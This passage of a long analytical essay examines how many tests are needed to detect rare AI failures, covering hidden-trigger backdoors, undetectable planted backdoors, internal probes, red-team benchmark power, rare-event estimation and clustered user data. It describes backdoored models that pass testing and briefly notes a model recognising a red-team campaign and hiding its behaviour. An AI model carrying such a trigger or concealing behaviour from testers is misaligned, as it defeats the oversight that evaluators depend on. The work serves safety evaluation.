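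Most testers are somewhere in between, with a rough idea of who the users will be. Suppose the tester has 20 candidate distributions and knows that one of them describes real use. Drawing each prompt from a randomly chosen candidate gives a trigger rate of at least p_D/20. If p_D = 0.1, the rate is at least 0.005, and 598 prompts are enough for a 95% chance of hitting the trigger. Not knowing which candidate is right multiplies the number of prompts needed by about 20.

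Wu and colleagues analyse a harder version of this problem, in which the tester must estimate the average loss to within ε in all m environments at once. If the environments have nothing in common, this takes on the order of m/ε² tests, no better than testing each one separately. If they overlap, the tester can draw the tests for all of them from one well-chosen distribution, and needs at most on the order of (1 + V)·ln(m/δ)/ε² tests, where V measures how far the worst-covered environment is from that shared distribution. When V is small, adding more environments requires few extra tests.

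### What cryptography adds

Srivastava's cryptographic theorem concerns a system for which every interaction in real use meets the trigger, so p_D = 1, while a random test almost never does. The theorem assumes that the tester can run only computations of feasible length, sees only the system's inputs and outputs, does not have the secret behind the trigger, and cannot compute the trigger condition for inputs it chooses. Under a standard but unproven cryptographic assumption, such a tester can tell the safe system from the unsafe one hardly better than chance. Srivastava stresses that the result fails if the tester can compute the trigger condition, because it could then construct a trigger input directly.

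Much of this result comes from the limits on access. If p_D = 1 and p is one in a trillion in the previous argument, the error after a million prompts is still at least L/4, to within one part in a million. This holds without any assumption about computing power. The hidden condition can also be simple, since two numbers are enough to describe the block in the construction of Wu and colleagues.

Both versions also fail if the tester gets real inputs. In Srivastava's cryptographic example, replaying one logged interaction would expose the system.

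Cryptography makes a difference when the tester can read the system itself. A tester who found the block's two numbers in the code would need only one prompt to confirm the failure. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes a stronger 2022 result by Goldwasser and colleagues, in which an attacker can plant a backdoor so that no feasible computation distinguishes the altered model from the original, even with a complete description of the model. The limit on computing power is essential because a tester with unlimited computing power and the full description could work out the model's output for every possible input.

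Because of such results, Christiano and colleagues turn to an easier task. Their defender gets the model's full description and one input, and must decide whether that input is a trigger, rather than judge the whole model. They require the attacker's method to work for a randomly chosen trigger, since an attacker who could choose the trigger could hide it too easily.

Rare triggers make this task easier for the defender. Suppose the backdoor changes the model's yes/no answer on at most a share p of inputs, and the original model belongs to a class with VC dimension d (the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way). Christiano and colleagues prove that the best success rate a defender with unlimited computing power can guarantee is 1 minus a quantity proportional to d·p, or 50% if that is higher. The defender labels a random sample of inputs with the suspect model,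 uses the sample to predict the answer on the suspicious input, and flags that input if the model's actual answer differs. When the trigger is rare, the sample almost never contains it, so the prediction reflects the original behaviour.

For example, with d = 10, p = one in a million and a sample of 3,161 inputs, the probability that the sample includes an altered answer is at most 0.32%, and the probability that the prediction is otherwise wrong is also at most 0.32%. The defender therefore catches more than 99% of triggers, and can improve on this by repeating the procedure and taking a majority vote.

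This guarantee is much harder to apply to a large AI system. The VC dimension of standard neural networks grows at least in proportion to the number of weights, so for a model with billions of weights the guarantee is useful only for triggers far rarer than one in a billion. Computing time is also an obstacle. Christiano and colleagues show that any class that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently, and they give a fast defence for small decision trees when the inputs are uniformly distributed. But they also show that, under cryptographic assumptions, general polynomial-size circuits have no efficient defence.

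### Probes of the system's internals

Testing outputs also cannot reveal every difference between systems. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, a 2026 conference paper on models that developers keep updating, proves that black-box tests cannot guarantee good behaviour after an update. Two models can give identical answers to every question and still react differently to the same fine-tuning, because their weights differ. This is a reason to examine a model's internals, though it does not show how much a tester gains by doing so.

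Srivastava's last theorem tries to measure that gain. A probe is a detector that reads the system's internal state and flags inputs on which the hidden condition seems active. Its sensitivity is the share of active cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of inactive cases that it correctly leaves unflagged. Let g be sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so that g is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for a useless one. According to the theorem, a tester can estimate the risk in real use to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, from

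18/(g²ε²)·ln(12/δ)

samples from testing and the same number from real use. (Srivastava writes γ for g.) If sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, then g = 0.8, and with ε = δ = 0.05 the formula gives about 61,700 samples of each kind.

The trigger rate p does not appear in this formula, so the probe may seem to have overcome the problem of rare triggers. But the theorem also gives the tester samples from real use, which none of the black-box theorems do. A tester who has those samples and can observe the loss on each one needs no probe. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, the plain average of the losses is accurate enough after

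ln(2/δ)/(2ε²)

samples. For the same ε and δ that is 738, or about 84 times fewer than the theorem asks for from real use alone. The comparison with black-box testing therefore shows the value of real-use data, not of looking inside.

The estimate in the theorem is also biased. Srivastava averages the loss separately over flagged and unflagged inputs, combines the two averages to correct for the probe's mistakes, and states that the corrected values are right on average. Suppose a probe has specificity 1 and sensitivity ½, and the trigger rate is ½ in both testing and real use. Every flagged input is a real trigger, so the average loss over flagged inputs is already correct. But the formula divides this average by g, which is ½, and so returns twice the true loss.

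The error carries over to the final estimate. If the system's loss is 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere, its true risk is 0.5, but the method converges to 0.67. More data cannot remove that difference, which is over three times the guaranteed ε. The proof weights each average by the share of inputs it covers, but the formula omits them.

Restoring the weights makes the estimates correct on average, but the tester must then divide the estimated loss on trigger inputs by the trigger rate in the test data. At p = 0.001, 61,700 test samples contain only about 62 trigger inputs, so rare triggers are a problem again. If the tester instead applies the repaired formula to graded samples from real use, the probe's readings cancel out of the final risk estimate, which becomes the plain average of the losses.

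A probe should be more useful when nobody can grade the outputs from real use, perhaps because they are private or the harm shows up only later. The probe can still estimate how often the hidden condition is active. By Hoeffding's inequality, ln(2/δ)/(2g²ε²) samples are enough, which is 1,153 in the same example, compared with 738 for a perfect probe.

To make this estimate, the tester needs to know the probe's error rates accurately. Suppose the condition is active in 0.1% of real interactions and the tester believes the specificity is 90% when it is really 89%. The estimate will be about 1.3%, roughly thirteen times the true rate. Measuring the sensitivity is harder still, because it takes examples in which the hidden condition is active, and a tester who had those would already have found the trigger. Testers can plant their own triggers and measure the probe on those, but it may perform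 differently on a trigger that someone else designed or that arose in training.

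## What a test without failures proves about the failure rate

A tester who asks for 2,995 clean interactions already has a trigger rate of one in 1,000 in mind. Often, though, a tester has finished a test without failures and wants to know how high the failure rate could still be.

### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that a single interaction produces a failure. (This equals the trigger rate if the system fails on every trigger and nowhere else.) If the interactions are independent, the system passes all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

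p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

because −ln(0.05) is 2.996. A system with a higher failure rate would have a clean record less than 5% of the time, so the tester can rule out such rates with 95% confidence. After 1,000 clean conversations, the upper bound is 0.3%.

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" in a 1983 medical article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. With 30 patients, the rule gives a bound of 10%, and the exact bound is 9.5%.

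The exact bound is a special case of a method that Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934, which also covers tests with failures. If k of the n interactions fail, the upper bound is the rate p at which k or fewer failures would occur with probability α:

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i)·pⁱ·(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i interactions out of n. For k = 0 the sum reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives the rule of three when α = 0.05. For large n, the 95% bound is about 4.74/n after one failure and 6.30/n after two. Some researchers report a lower bound as well and allow α/2 for each side, as Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, do. The upper bound after a clean record is then about 3.69/n.

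After n interactions without a failure, no rule with 95% confidence can report an upper bound on the failure rate below about 3/n. Suppose a tester reports a bound of 0.2% after 1,000 clean interactions, when 3/n is 0.3%. A system with a failure rate of 0.25% would produce a clean record 8% of the time, and the reported bound would then be wrong. The tester's rule therefore does not have 95% confidence, which allows an error at most 5% of the time.

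The 95% describes how often the method gives a bound that holds, whatever the true failure rate. This differs from the probability that a system with no failures in testing is below the bound, because that probability also depends on the mix of systems tested. If 90% of the systems fail at a rate of 0.4% and the rest never fail, about 14% of those that pass 1,000 interactions have the 0.4% rate, which is above the 0.3% bound.

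### Failure-free miles for self-driving cars

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research organisation, used this calculation to ask whether test drives could prove self-driving cars safe. Crashes in the US killed 32,719 people in 2013, or about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. That distance is 3 divided by the human death rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover it, and at the time no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

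The largest fleet, Waymo's, has now passed the target of 275 million miles. In October 2026 the chief executive of Alphabet, Waymo's parent company, put the fleet's total at more than 300 million autonomous miles, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). Waymo adds about 50 million each quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). But the target applies only if there were no deaths over that distance, and Alphabet's figure doesn't cover deaths. One death would raise the target to 435 million miles, and two would raise it to 578 million.

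Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla's robotaxis have driven about 10 million autonomous miles, though it is unclear whether that includes supervised driving. Even if nobody died, 10 million miles only gives an upper bound of 30 deaths per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human rate.

These calculations assume that every mile is drawn from the same distribution and has the same driver. But developers change the software during testing, so part of the record belongs to older versions. An average over all miles can also hide a high failure rate in a rare situation. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the United States in November 2026 after repeated incidents in construction zones. If such zones made up one mile in 10,000, then 300 million miles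 would include only 30,000 miles in them. Even with no failures in those 30,000 miles, the failure rate in construction zones could still be one per 10,000 miles.

### How far a clean result should move the odds

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a likelihood ratio to measure how much more a tester should trust the system, which an upper bound does not show. Kaur assumes the system is either dangerous, with a harm rate of p, or acceptable, with a lower rate of r·p, where the improvement ratio r is between 0 and 1. Kaur mostly sets r = 0.5 because halving the harm rate is a common claim in safety reports.

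The dangerous system gives a clean result on n independent prompts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the acceptable one with probability (1 − r·p)ⁿ. By Bayes' rule, a clean result multiplies the odds that the system is dangerous by

Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − r·p)]ⁿ

For small p, ln Λ is close to −n·p·(1 − r). Let τ be the factor by which the tester wants to multiply those odds, such as 0.1 for a tenfold reduction. Then Λ is at most τ once n reaches about

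−ln τ/(p·(1 − r))

If r = 0, the acceptable system never does harm, and setting τ = 0.05 and p = 0.001 gives n = 2,996, almost the same as the count for a rare trigger. If r = 0.5, n doubles, because the acceptable system also becomes less likely to produce a clean result as n grows.

The right τ depends on the stakes. A regulator who thinks that releasing a dangerous system is 100 times as costly as delaying an acceptable one should approve the release once the odds of danger fall to 1 in 100. Starting from even odds, that means τ = 0.01. Kaur works out how many clean prompts each standard takes, with r = 0.5 for the changes in odds:

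| What the clean result should achieve | Harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of danger | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |
| Leave a dangerous system at most a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that responds safely to all of them has a harm rate of at most 0.57% on such prompts, with 95% confidence. But a model with a harm rate of 0.1% would still have a 59.4% chance of responding safely to all 520. A test without failures multiplies the odds that the rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by 0.77, so a tester who initially thought the two rates equally likely would now give 0.1% a probability of about 44%. If the two candidate rates were 1%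 and 0.5% instead, the tester's probability for the higher rate would fall from 50% to about 7%.

### The audit of eight test suites

Developers also use these suites to compare two models. Kaur calculated the statistical power of eight suites, meaning the chance that each would detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, which has 250 prompts, to 59.3% for a version of SafetyBench with 2,100. It was 22.6% for AdvBench and 18.7% for HarmBench, which has 400 prompts. Reaching 80% power would take about 3,679 prompts per model, or 4,670 if the test must also detect a rise in the harm rate.

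In this calculation, the suites differ only in their number of prompts. The 1% harm rate is an assumption, and the power of a real comparison depends heavily on the actual rate. At 8%, half of the suites have enough power. Kaur acknowledges that the smallest and largest suites are not good examples of tests for harm. The 250 XSTest prompts are safe requests that show whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. The figures for AdvBench and HarmBench are therefore more informative.

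A suite that is too small to compare two models can still be large enough to test one. If a model has a harm rate of 1%, a suite needs 299 prompts to keep the model's chance of passing below 5%, and seven of the eight suites have that many. If the harm rate is 0.1%, a suite needs 2,995 prompts, and none of the eight is that large. Kaur therefore rejects both the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless and the practice of citing them for every kind of harm. They are adequate for harms that occur about once in 100 prompts, but far too small for harms that occur once in 10,000 prompts or less often.

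Kaur goes further and argues that below some harm rate no feasible benchmark can help. With a limit of 100,000 prompts, even halving the odds is impossible for harm rates below about 0.0014%. The limit is Kaur's choice, and a laboratory that could run ten million independent prompts would lower this threshold by a factor of 100. Writing that many prompts that really are independent may be harder than paying for the answers. (Prompts from a shared template count for less, for the same reason as repeated interactions with one user.)

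In Kaur's comparison, at a harm rate of 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful answer. Both results favour the acceptable system, so the comparison does not show that evidence of safety outweighs evidence of danger. The dangerous system would produce about five harmful answers and the acceptable one two or three, so seeing only one points towards the lower rate. Below a harm rate of about 0.27%, a single harmful answer points towards the dangerous system instead, a change Kaur notes. For much rarer harms, one harmful answer nearly doubles the odds of danger and a clean result barely changes them.

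These results apply to the harm rate on the benchmark's own prompts. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that benchmark prompts resemble one another about three times as much as they resemble the real queries. But the real queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how well the benchmarks represent actual attacks.

### What counts as one trial

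The n in these formulas is the number of independent trials, which can be hard to identify in published results. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2. Anthropic reported there that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. Treating each prompt as one trial implies a harm rate between 0.33% and 3.09% per prompt. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the harm rate per response, which is the rate that matters to users.

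Kaur counts an entire adaptive campaign as one trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts. The prompts share a strategy and tend to fail together if it is wrong, so a hundred refusals from one campaign are much weaker evidence than a hundred independent refusals. A second trial requires a different operator or random seed, with nothing carried over from the first.

That single trial can still give more evidence than thousands of benchmark prompts. Suppose a campaign gets harmful answers from 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it gets none from the system being tested, the odds that the system is dangerous fall by a factor of 0.9/0.1 = 9. At a harm rate of 0.1%, with r = 0.5, a passive benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to lower the odds as much.

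How much a tester learns from a failed campaign depends on the difference between its success rates against dangerous and acceptable systems. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous systems and 85% of acceptable ones, the tester learns little when it fails, and five failures in a row are weaker evidence than one failure of the more discriminating campaign. Kaur chose these percentages for illustration. To measure the success rate against dangerous systems, a laboratory needs a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur says laboratories often build such models but almost never report the result. The measured rate will be too high if the model under test recognises the campaign and hides its behaviour, while the reference model does not.

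The campaign's advantage comes from the attacker knowing where to look. If a trigger has no pattern and a rate of 0.1%, the attacker's skill doesn't help, and a campaign of 100 prompts has only a 9.5% chance of finding it. A campaign that finds nothing is therefore only weak evidence that no such trigger exists.

### Forecasting from near-failures

A tester who sees no failures in 1,000 trials cannot tell from that result whether the failure rate is one in a million or one in a trillion. Several methods estimate rates well below 1/n, where n is the number of trials, by giving the tester more information, assuming more about the system, or both. They are consistent with the lower bounds, which apply to testers who see only the system's outputs and must allow for every possible system.

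The probability that a model assigns to answers it did not give is one source of information. According to *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026), a refusal shows only that one sampled answer was safe. The same prompt might produce a harmful answer one time in 10,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability, and use the highest values in a small test to forecast the highest values in a much larger deployment.

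Jones and colleagues base their forecast on extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. They assume that, for large n, −ln Q(n) follows a power law in n. They fit this law to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and extrapolate to larger n.

For example, suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one query in 1,000 has one above one in 10,000. Then −ln Q falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third again with each further tenfold increase in rarity, one query in 100,000 has an elicitation probability above 1.7%. A small measurement error can change this forecast a lot. If the second probability were one in 30,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast would be 0.3%.

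Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, mostly with versions of Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 models. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% of the forecasts for the single riskiest query were within a factor of ten. The average error for that query was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

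The method assumes that queries in the test and in real use come from the same distribution, and that the power law continues beyond the test. Jones and colleagues checked the method only for deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test, while deployed models handle billions of queries a day. The method must fail on Srivastava's pair of systems when the test misses the trigger. The safe and unsafe systems have identical elicitation probabilities on every query outside the trigger set, so both get the same forecast.

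### Estimates from the model's internals

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, want to estimate the risk of a catastrophe even when nobody can find an input that causes one. Their paper *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of a catastrophe that requires 20 internal features to be active at once. If each feature is active 1% of the time and they are independent, the probability is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. No practical amount of sampling could measure a rate that low. But this estimate depends on the features being independent. If all 20 respond to the same unusual topic, they might be active together 1% of the time.

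Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this kind of estimate on three small language models with one, two and four layers. They fed the models random text from eight precisely defined distributions and asked how often a given token (a word or part of a word) would be the model's top choice for the next token. They measured the true rates from about 4.3 billion samples per distribution and selected tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could use 65,536 runs of the model, so random sampling would almost always give an estimate of zero.

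"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares two approaches. Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution altered to make the rare output more common, then gives each hit less weight the more the alteration favoured that input. It still has to find inputs that produce the output, whereas activation extrapolation can give an estimate without finding any. The best version of activation extrapolation splits the model's final internal state into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent, so it can pair every first part in the sample with every second part. This turns 65,536 observations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

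Importance sampling gave the best estimates, and both approaches beat random sampling. Wu and Hilton still think activation extrapolation could be useful, because searching for inputs sometimes can't work. For example, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen hash, but the hash's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

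In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out a problem with the comparison. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which a real tester would not know. Parulekar and Liu score the estimates without this adjustment and find that importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest outputs, while the independence assumption tends to produce overestimates. Their own method, which approaches the rare event through a series of less rare ones, is more accurate than activation extrapolation on two of the three models and about equal on the third. But if underestimates are much worse than overestimates, activation extrapolation can be the better choice because it tends to overestimate.

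These methods can estimate failure rates below 1/n because the tester knows the exact input distribution and can read the model's internal states. They have worked only for single tokens in tiny models. The results on undetectable backdoors also imply that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no feasible method can detect every planted trigger from the weights.

### When a known share of users are attackers

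Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, ask how often a model will violate its safety policy if a given fraction of its users are adversarial. That fraction, which they write as η, corresponds to the trigger-prone share q. They use subset simulation, a technique from structural engineering that breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. A probability of one in 100,000 becomes five steps of one in ten, each conditional on the last. With 20,000 samples per step, this takes about 100,000 samples, while plain random sampling needs about ten million to get within 10% of the true probability.

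The steps require a score that rises as an answer gets closer to a violation. *SCARCE* computes one from the internal states of Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model that judges whether text is safe. It therefore assumes that violations occupy a recognisable region of those states. It also needs labelled examples to correct for cases where the score doesn't match the judge's verdict.

For q of 0.1% or more, the estimates differed from reference values by 2.6% on average. The reference values were uncertain by about 28% in either direction, so the true error could be much larger. The error rose to about 42% for another style of attack, and refitting the correction on examples of the new attacks reduced it to 2.9%.

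The test was also easier than the small probabilities suggest, since the violation is rare only because attackers are rare. Wang and colleagues assume that ordinary users cause almost no violations, so the overall rate is the share of attackers, q, times the success rate of their attacks, which was 5% to 25%. If the success rate is 10%, a tester can measure it to within about 10% of its value by running 900 independent attacks, then multiply by q. The method takes q as given, so if the true q is ten times larger than assumed, the true violation rate is also ten times larger than the estimate.

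*SCARCE* guarantees, under an assumption about its estimator's bias, that the estimate is at most 20 times the true value with 95% probability. The estimate could still be too low by any factor, and underestimates are more dangerous for a safety tester.

### Proving that harm is possible

Nazeri and colleagues avoid statistical assumptions by computing only a *lower* bound on the probability of a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to each option, so its possible answers form a tree, and the probability of any branch is the product of the probabilities along it. The algorithm explores part of the tree and adds up the probabilities of the branches that a judge labels harmful. The total cannot exceed the true probability because it includes only the branches the algorithm has found.

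To find harmful branches quickly, the algorithm prioritises those where the model's internal state resembles its state during known harmful answers. If this resemblance is a poor guide to harm, the bound will be low but still correct. The guarantee requires access to the token probabilities. It also requires that once the judge labels a partial answer harmful, the answer counts as harmful however it continues.

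In one experiment, researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, for the ingredients of an explosive. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers, and the Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of a harmful answer ran from 0 to 4.9%. The researchers' algorithm proved that this probability was at least 5.95 in ten million. If it were exactly that, a tester would need to sample about 1.7 million answers on average to see the first harmful one. An answer counted as harmful if it contained any item from a short list of chemical names, so the bound is only a crude measure of harmful behaviour.

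This does not conflict with the limits on testing, because the algorithm uses probabilities that a black-box tester does not see. It also covers only one prompt, so it gives no information about triggers in other prompts. A lower bound on the failure rate can show that a system is unsafe, but it cannot establish safety. In this experiment, the upper bound was 4.9%, about 80,000 times the lower bound, and it came from the same formula as the rule of three.

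## How many users are needed, however long each one is observed

The rule of three assumes that interactions are independent, but interactions with the same user rarely are. A user who discusses a mental health crisis with an assistant today is much more likely than others to do so tomorrow, while most users never will. A tester can therefore learn much less from 10,000 interactions with 500 users than from one interaction with each of 10,000 users. Observing users for longer does not always make up for having too few of them.

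### Most users never meet the trigger

Suppose a share q of users are trigger-prone, meaning they can encounter the trigger, and each of their interactions contains it with probability s. If all users interact equally often, the overall trigger rate is p = q·s. A tester observes N randomly chosen users for m interactions each, and the system fails whenever the trigger occurs.

A user's record is clean if the user is not trigger-prone, which has probability 1 − q, or is trigger-prone but happens to miss the trigger m times. All N records are clean with probability

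[(1 − q) + q·(1 − s)^m]^N

Observing each user for longer pushes (1 − s)^m towards zero, but the whole expression never falls below (1 − q)^N, the chance that the sample contains no trigger-prone user. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3/q users, whatever m is.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. With q = 0.0015, a tester needs 1,996 users for a 95% chance of including at least one such person. The estimate for possible signs of psychosis or mania is 0.07%, which raises the number of users needed to 4,279.

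The post also allows a rough estimate of s for emotional reliance on the assistant. OpenAI found signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages. If these users write as many messages as anyone else, a fifth of their messages show the signs, so s = 0.2. They may well write more, which would make s smaller. The table treats each message as one interaction and gives the numbers needed for a 95% chance of meeting the trigger at least once.

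| Interactions per user | Users needed | Interactions in all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,985 | 9,985 |
| 5 | 2,970 | 14,850 |
| 20 | 2,019 | 40,380 |
| 100 | 1,996 | 199,600 |

One interaction per user needs the fewest interactions but the most users. Beyond about 20 interactions each, longer records save almost no users.

A tester who overlooks this can badly underestimate the chance of missing the trigger. At p = 0.0003, that chance is only 5% with about 10,000 independent interactions. It rises to 48% if the 10,000 interactions come from 500 users with 20 each, and to 86% if they come from 100 users with 100 each. For the same reason, even if 1,000 users all have clean records, however long, the share of trigger-prone users could still be 0.3%.

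OpenAI's figures are weekly shares, so we cannot tell from them how much a tester would gain by observing users for a year. If the same 0.15% of users show the signs every week, the tester gains nothing and still needs 1,996 users. If the signs come from passing crises that affect different users each week, 7.8% of users show them within a year, and 37 users are enough. I expect the number needed to lie between 37 and 1,996.

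The shares are also hard to measure. OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change them significantly, and that it has to accept some false positives to detect enough real cases. If half of the flagged users were false positives, the tester would need 3,993 users instead of 1,996.

Recruiting users who are more likely to be trigger-prone helps more than sampling users at random. If a tester can find a group in which 10% are trigger-prone, 29 users are enough for a 95% chance of including at least one. OpenAI does something similar by also testing its models on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations, but that requires knowing what difficult conversations look like.

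### What extra interactions with the same user are worth

Survey statisticians measure the cost of repeated observations with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)·ρ

where ρ is the correlation between two observations from the same cluster, here two interactions with the same user. The variance of an average over all the interactions is larger by this factor than if they were independent. The formula comes from adding up one user's m interactions. Their total has m variance terms and m(m − 1) covariance terms, each ρ times as large.

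Kaur applies the design effect to benchmark prompts that share a template. With 25 prompts per template and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 1,000 prompts carry about as much information as 294 independent ones.

The design effect also limits how much information a fixed group of users can provide. As m grows, the information from N users approaches that of N/ρ independent interactions. With ρ = 0.1, 100 users never provide more information than 1,000 independent interactions, even if each talks to the assistant every day for years.

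In the emotional-reliance example, ρ is almost exactly s, or 0.2, so N users provide the equivalent of at most about 5N independent interactions. Reaching the required 9,985 therefore takes about 1,995 users, which agrees with the exposure formula. The two methods differ for shorter records: at 20 interactions per user, the design effect gives about 2,390 users, although 2,019 are enough. Kaur calls such substitutions a first-order heuristic and recommends models in which the failure rate varies between clusters.

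In the Claude 2 model card, each of the 328 prompts has a cluster of five responses, so the 1,640 responses are equivalent to between 328 (if ρ = 1) and 1,640 (if ρ = 0) independent responses. The four prompts that Anthropic flagged could have produced between four and 20 harmful responses.

Kaur points out a clue about ρ in the card, which describes a flagged case where the attack disrupted about half of the sampled responses. If responses were independent and harmful at a rate of 4 in 1,640, the chance that any of the 328 prompts would produce two or more harmful responses is about 2%. The responses were therefore probably correlated, and the effective sample was well below 1,640.

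### Users who disagree about the right response

A system that learns from its users' judgements needs enough users to outweigh individual mistakes. In *A PAC Framework for Aggregating Agents' Judgments*, Zhang and Conitzer (2019) study a learner that asks people how an AI system should decide particular cases. They assume that there is one correct rule and that each person holds a noisy copy of it. Each person answers every question according to their copy, so asking the same person more questions teaches the learner more about that copy, including its mistakes.

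In Zhang and Conitzer's main example, each case has k yes/no features. A rule gives each feature a weight of +1 or −1, and its verdict depends on whether the weighted total is positive. Each person has each weight right with probability r, independently of everyone else. They write r as 1 − η/2, so r = 60% corresponds to η = 0.8. The learner must recover the whole correct rule with probability at least 1 − δ.

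To find the minimum number of people, they suppose that the learner knows every person's complete rule, which is the most it could get from any number of answers. It can then do no better than take a majority vote on each feature. The chance that the majority is wrong about a feature shrinks roughly like exp(−N·(2r − 1)²/2), and it has to fall to about δ/k for all k votes to come out right. The number of people must therefore be at least of the order of

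ln(k/δ)/(2r − 1)²

This formula applies only when mistakes are reasonably common. If r = 1, one user is enough, as Zhang and Conitzer note elsewhere, but the formula still grows with k because the last step of their proof uses an approximation that fails when r = 1.

Suppose 60% of people are right on a single yes/no judgement. The two-point method compares a world where "yes" is correct with one where "no" is correct, and the KL divergence between them is 0.081 for one person's opinion. By the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, keeping the error probability to 5% takes at least 20 people. The data-processing inequality raises this lower bound to 33. The true minimum is 67, the number a majority vote needs, because no method beats a majority vote here. Getting 100 such judgements right at once takes about 260 people.

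The total number of answers has a separate minimum, on the order of k/(2r − 1)². Identifying the k weights takes k bits of information. When r is close to one half, a person's verdict on a random case agrees with the correct one only slightly more than half the time, so each answer provides at most on the order of (2r − 1)² bits. For k = 100 and r = 60%, ignoring constants, this minimum is 2,500 answers, while the first formula gives 190 people. Zhang and Conitzer prove this second bound only for learners that ask each person one question, but they also give a method that comes close to both minimums. Their learner can therefore use fewer people by asking each one more questions, but it still needs at least the number of people set by the first minimum.

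Experts agree more often. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether model responses in mental health conversations were desirable, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. If each clinician is independently right with probability r, two of them agree with probability r² + (1 − r)², so r is between 82% and 87%. A majority vote of three to five clinicians, depending on r, would then be wrong at most 5% of the time.

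However, the calculation assumes that people's mistakes are independent. Zhang and Conitzer mention an extreme case in which the noise turns the correct rule into the same wrong rule for everybody. Asking more people then only makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

### Users who want different things

Zhang and Conitzer say that the single correct rule may be only a useful fiction. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) do not assume such a rule in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*. They train a reward model, which predicts which of two answers a person will prefer, and let its predictions differ between users.

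They prove a PAC bound on how far a given model's average loss in training can be from its average loss over the whole population. With losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the difference is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

[g + √(g² + 18·g·N·(W/m + B))]/(3N)

where g = ln(2/δ), W is the average variance of the loss within one user's examples, and B is the variance between users' average losses. The number of examples per user, m, reduces only W. For illustration, take δ = 0.05, W = 0.04 and B = 0.01:

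| Users | Examples per user | Bound on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.074 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.047 |
| 100 | unlimited | 0.042 |
| 400 | 1 | 0.034 |

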